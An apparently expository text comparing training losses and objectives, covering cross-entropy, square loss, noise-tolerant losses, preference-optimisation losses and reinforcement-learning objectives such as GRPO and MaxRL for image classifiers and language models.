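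*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet, once with cross-entropy and once with REINFORCE, which samples predictions, rewards the correct ones and follows an estimate of the gradient of expected accuracy. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an untrained network gives the correct class a probability p of about 0.001. The network improved steadily under cross-entropy. Under REINFORCE, p was still below 0.003 for every sampled image after 1,500 steps, although the learning rate had been chosen from eight values between 0.001 and 1. The estimated gradients were tiny even with 131,072 samples per image, so the main cause is the flatness of the objective rather than sampling noise.

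### Square loss against cross-entropy

Cross-entropy is not the only loss that avoids the plateau. In *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, Hui and Belkin (2020) replaced cross-entropy with the square loss in published training recipes for language, speech and vision networks. They raised the learning rate for the square loss and rescaled the loss when there were 42 or more classes, but kept the other settings. With five random starts per task, the square loss was at least as accurate as cross-entropy on 22 of 28 tasks.

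| Task | Network | Measure | Square loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase detection (MRPC) | BERT | accuracy | 83.8% | 82.1% |
| Paraphrase detection (MRPC) | LSTM+CNN | accuracy | 73.2% | 69.4% |
| Text prediction (enwik8) | Transformer-XL | accuracy | 76.7% | 77.5% |
| Speech recognition (Librispeech) | VGG+BLSTM | word errors | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| Speech recognition (Librispeech) | Transformer | word errors | 9.4% | 9.2% |

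Most of the gaps are smaller than these. Some of the square loss's advantage on Librispeech came from longer training. With the number of epochs that suited cross-entropy, its word error rate was 10.3%. The square loss did best in language and speech, where it won or tied 19 of 22 tasks, and was about even with cross-entropy in vision. Hui and Belkin warn against reading too much into this, because cross-entropy had a significant lead on only one vision network.

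The rescaling suggests that the square loss has its own weakness. If it averages over 1,000 classes and every score is zero, the slope for the true class is only 2/1,000. Chen and colleagues, who did not report a similar rescaling, found that the square loss was the only method that couldn't match the others on CIFAR-10 after long training. The comparison therefore depends on tuning, and it is hard to call either loss better in general.

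Later work has narrowed the question but not settled it. In 2021, Simon Kornblith and colleagues reported that several alternatives slightly outperformed plain cross-entropy on ImageNet but produced features that transferred less well to other tasks. In 2023, Hui, Belkin and Stephen Wright added a square loss on the wrong classes to cross-entropy and got better results than with either loss alone.

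### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

A flat region in the loss helps when labels are wrong. If a cat photograph is labelled "truck" and the network gives "truck" a probability p of 0.001, the gradient pushing that score up has size 0.999 under cross-entropy but only about 0.001 under expected accuracy, whose loss is 1 - p. This loss is also symmetric, so random label noise doesn't move its minimiser. But the gradient is just as small for a rare, correctly labelled truck that the network hasn't yet learned to recognise, so the network learns almost nothing from it.

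Zhilu Zhang and Mert Sabuncu proposed generalised cross-entropy in 2018. The loss is (1 - p^c)/c, where p is the predicted probability of the true class and c is a constant between 0 and 1. It approaches cross-entropy as c tends to 0 and equals 1 - p at c = 1. Its gradient with respect to the true class's score has magnitude p^c (1 - p), which is about 0.008 when p = 0.001 and c = 0.7, their usual choice. The loss is not convex in the scores, but Mao and colleagues show that it has the same square-root transfer rate as cross-entropy.

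Zhang and Sabuncu found that generalised cross-entropy clearly improved on cross-entropy when they changed labels at random. In the noisy CIFAR-10 test of *Linear-Core Surrogates*, where ambiguous images were more likely to get wrong labels, it barely improved on cross-entropy, while the convex linear-core loss gained 2.6 points with 40% of the labels wrong. The symmetry argument assumes noise that does not depend on the image, which may explain part of the difference.

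### Surrogate losses in language models

Language models are trained on several of these losses in turn, starting with cross-entropy in pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an untrained model gives the right token a probability of about 0.00002, so expected accuracy would provide almost no gradient.

Preference training comes later and uses pairs of responses in which a person or another model preferred one. The margin m is a constant times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, each of which compares the response's probability under the model with its probability under a fixed reference copy. Direct Preference Optimization uses the logistic loss of this margin, and related methods use the hinge loss and the squared loss (1 - m)². In 2024 Yunhao Tang and colleagues grouped these methods as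 Generalized Preference Optimization, which allows any suitable convex function of m.

The model starts as a copy of the reference, so m is 0 for every pair. The logistic, hinge and squared losses have slopes of -1/2, -1 and -2 there, so their first full gradient steps differ only in length. At m = 1, the hinge loss becomes flat, while the logistic loss still has a slope of -0.27. The squared loss starts to rise at that point, which keeps the model closer to the reference. Tang and colleagues found that the variants reach similar trade-offs between staying close to the reference and performing well when each is tuned separately. Here the loss is convex only in m, which isn't linear even in the model's scores when responses have several tokens.

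Reinforcement learning then drops the surrogate. The model samples answers to a question, a checker marks each as right or wrong, and training raises the probability of the right ones. Let p now be the probability that a sampled answer is right. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that the popular algorithms all maximize some increasing function of p. This function is p itself for REINFORCE and close to ln p for methods that train only on the correct samples. For GRPO, a widely used method that subtracts the average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, it is close to the arcsine of √p.

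*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes an objective of the last kind, MaxRL, which averages over only the correct samples. With N samples, its expected gradient is the gradient of p multiplied by (1 - (1 - p)^N)/p. As N grows, this factor approaches 1/p, the factor in the gradient of log p. The table shows the gradient with respect to the correct answer's score when the model makes a single softmax choice.

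| Objective | p = 0.001 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of p | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| MaxRL, 16 samples | 0.016 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| GRPO, many samples | 0.032 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Expected reward | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The direct objective works after pretraining because the model already has a reasonable probability p of answering correctly. When p is at least 0.1, the gradient of the expected reward is at least a tenth as large as the gradient of the logarithm, and a larger step size can make up for most of the difference. At p = 0.001, it is a thousandth as large. Sampling is also a problem at that probability, because 16 attempts at a question all fail 98% of the time, and then no choice of objective helps. Davis and Recht state that the approach requires a base model that already answers some of the questions correctly.

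### After pretraining

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) constructed a task in which training with cross-entropy stalls and reinforcement learning succeeds. The model sees 50 values of +1 or -1 and has to give their product. A quarter of the training sequences show the multiplication one factor at a time, and the rest show only the product. A small transformer easily learns to multiply step by step, but it can't learn to produce the product in one step. After millions of sequences, its most likely response was still to guess the product directly, which was correct half the time.

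The cause is a mismatch of targets. The model learned to reproduce the frequencies in its data, as cross-entropy trains it to do. The first token of a long answer is the first input value. If a share s of the sequences are long, then after writing that token the model continues with probability 2s/(1 + s). This exceeds 1/2 only if s is above 1/3, the threshold that Tsilivis and colleagues found in their experiments. Training on correct answers alone raises s. All the long answers are correct but only half of the short ones are, so each round doubles the odds of a long answer. One round takes s from 25% to 40%, past the threshold. In the experiments, accuracy rose from chance to 100% almost at once. However, reinforcement learning that started too early in pretraining sometimes failed.

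The evidence on the other side concerns questions that are still hard after pretraining. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compares MaxRL with GRPO and with RLOO, a version of REINFORCE that subtracts the average reward of the other samples. When a transformer with 3 million parameters was trained to solve mazes, first from worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning, RLOO with 128 samples per maze did worse than MaxRL with 4. On mathematics problems, with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO when the model had one attempt. When it had many attempts and a perfect checker, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples for the same success rate. This is probably because GRPO and RLOO drive pass rates towards 0 and 1, so the model stops solving some questions that it could once solve occasionally.

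*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by analyzing the gradient. REINFORCE barely changes the probabilities of unlikely tokens and mostly affects tokens that are already likely, while likelihood training on a supplied answer raises that answer's probability, however low it was.

The direct objective remains competitive on the measure it optimises. In *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), plain policy gradient did well when the goal was to get at least one correct answer in one or four attempts. On a small set of school mathematics problems, GRPO and RLOO reached their best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 epochs, and MaxRL overtook them only after about 30.

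Davis and Recht compare the choice between GRPO and REINFORCE to the choice between the logistic and hinge losses. The best one depends on the task, and a flexible enough model that reaches the global maximum gives every question a pass rate of 1 under any of them. The comparison is fair for the maximum but too generous for training, because the logistic and hinge losses both have large gradients on a badly wrong example, whereas the expected reward has a gradient close to zero.
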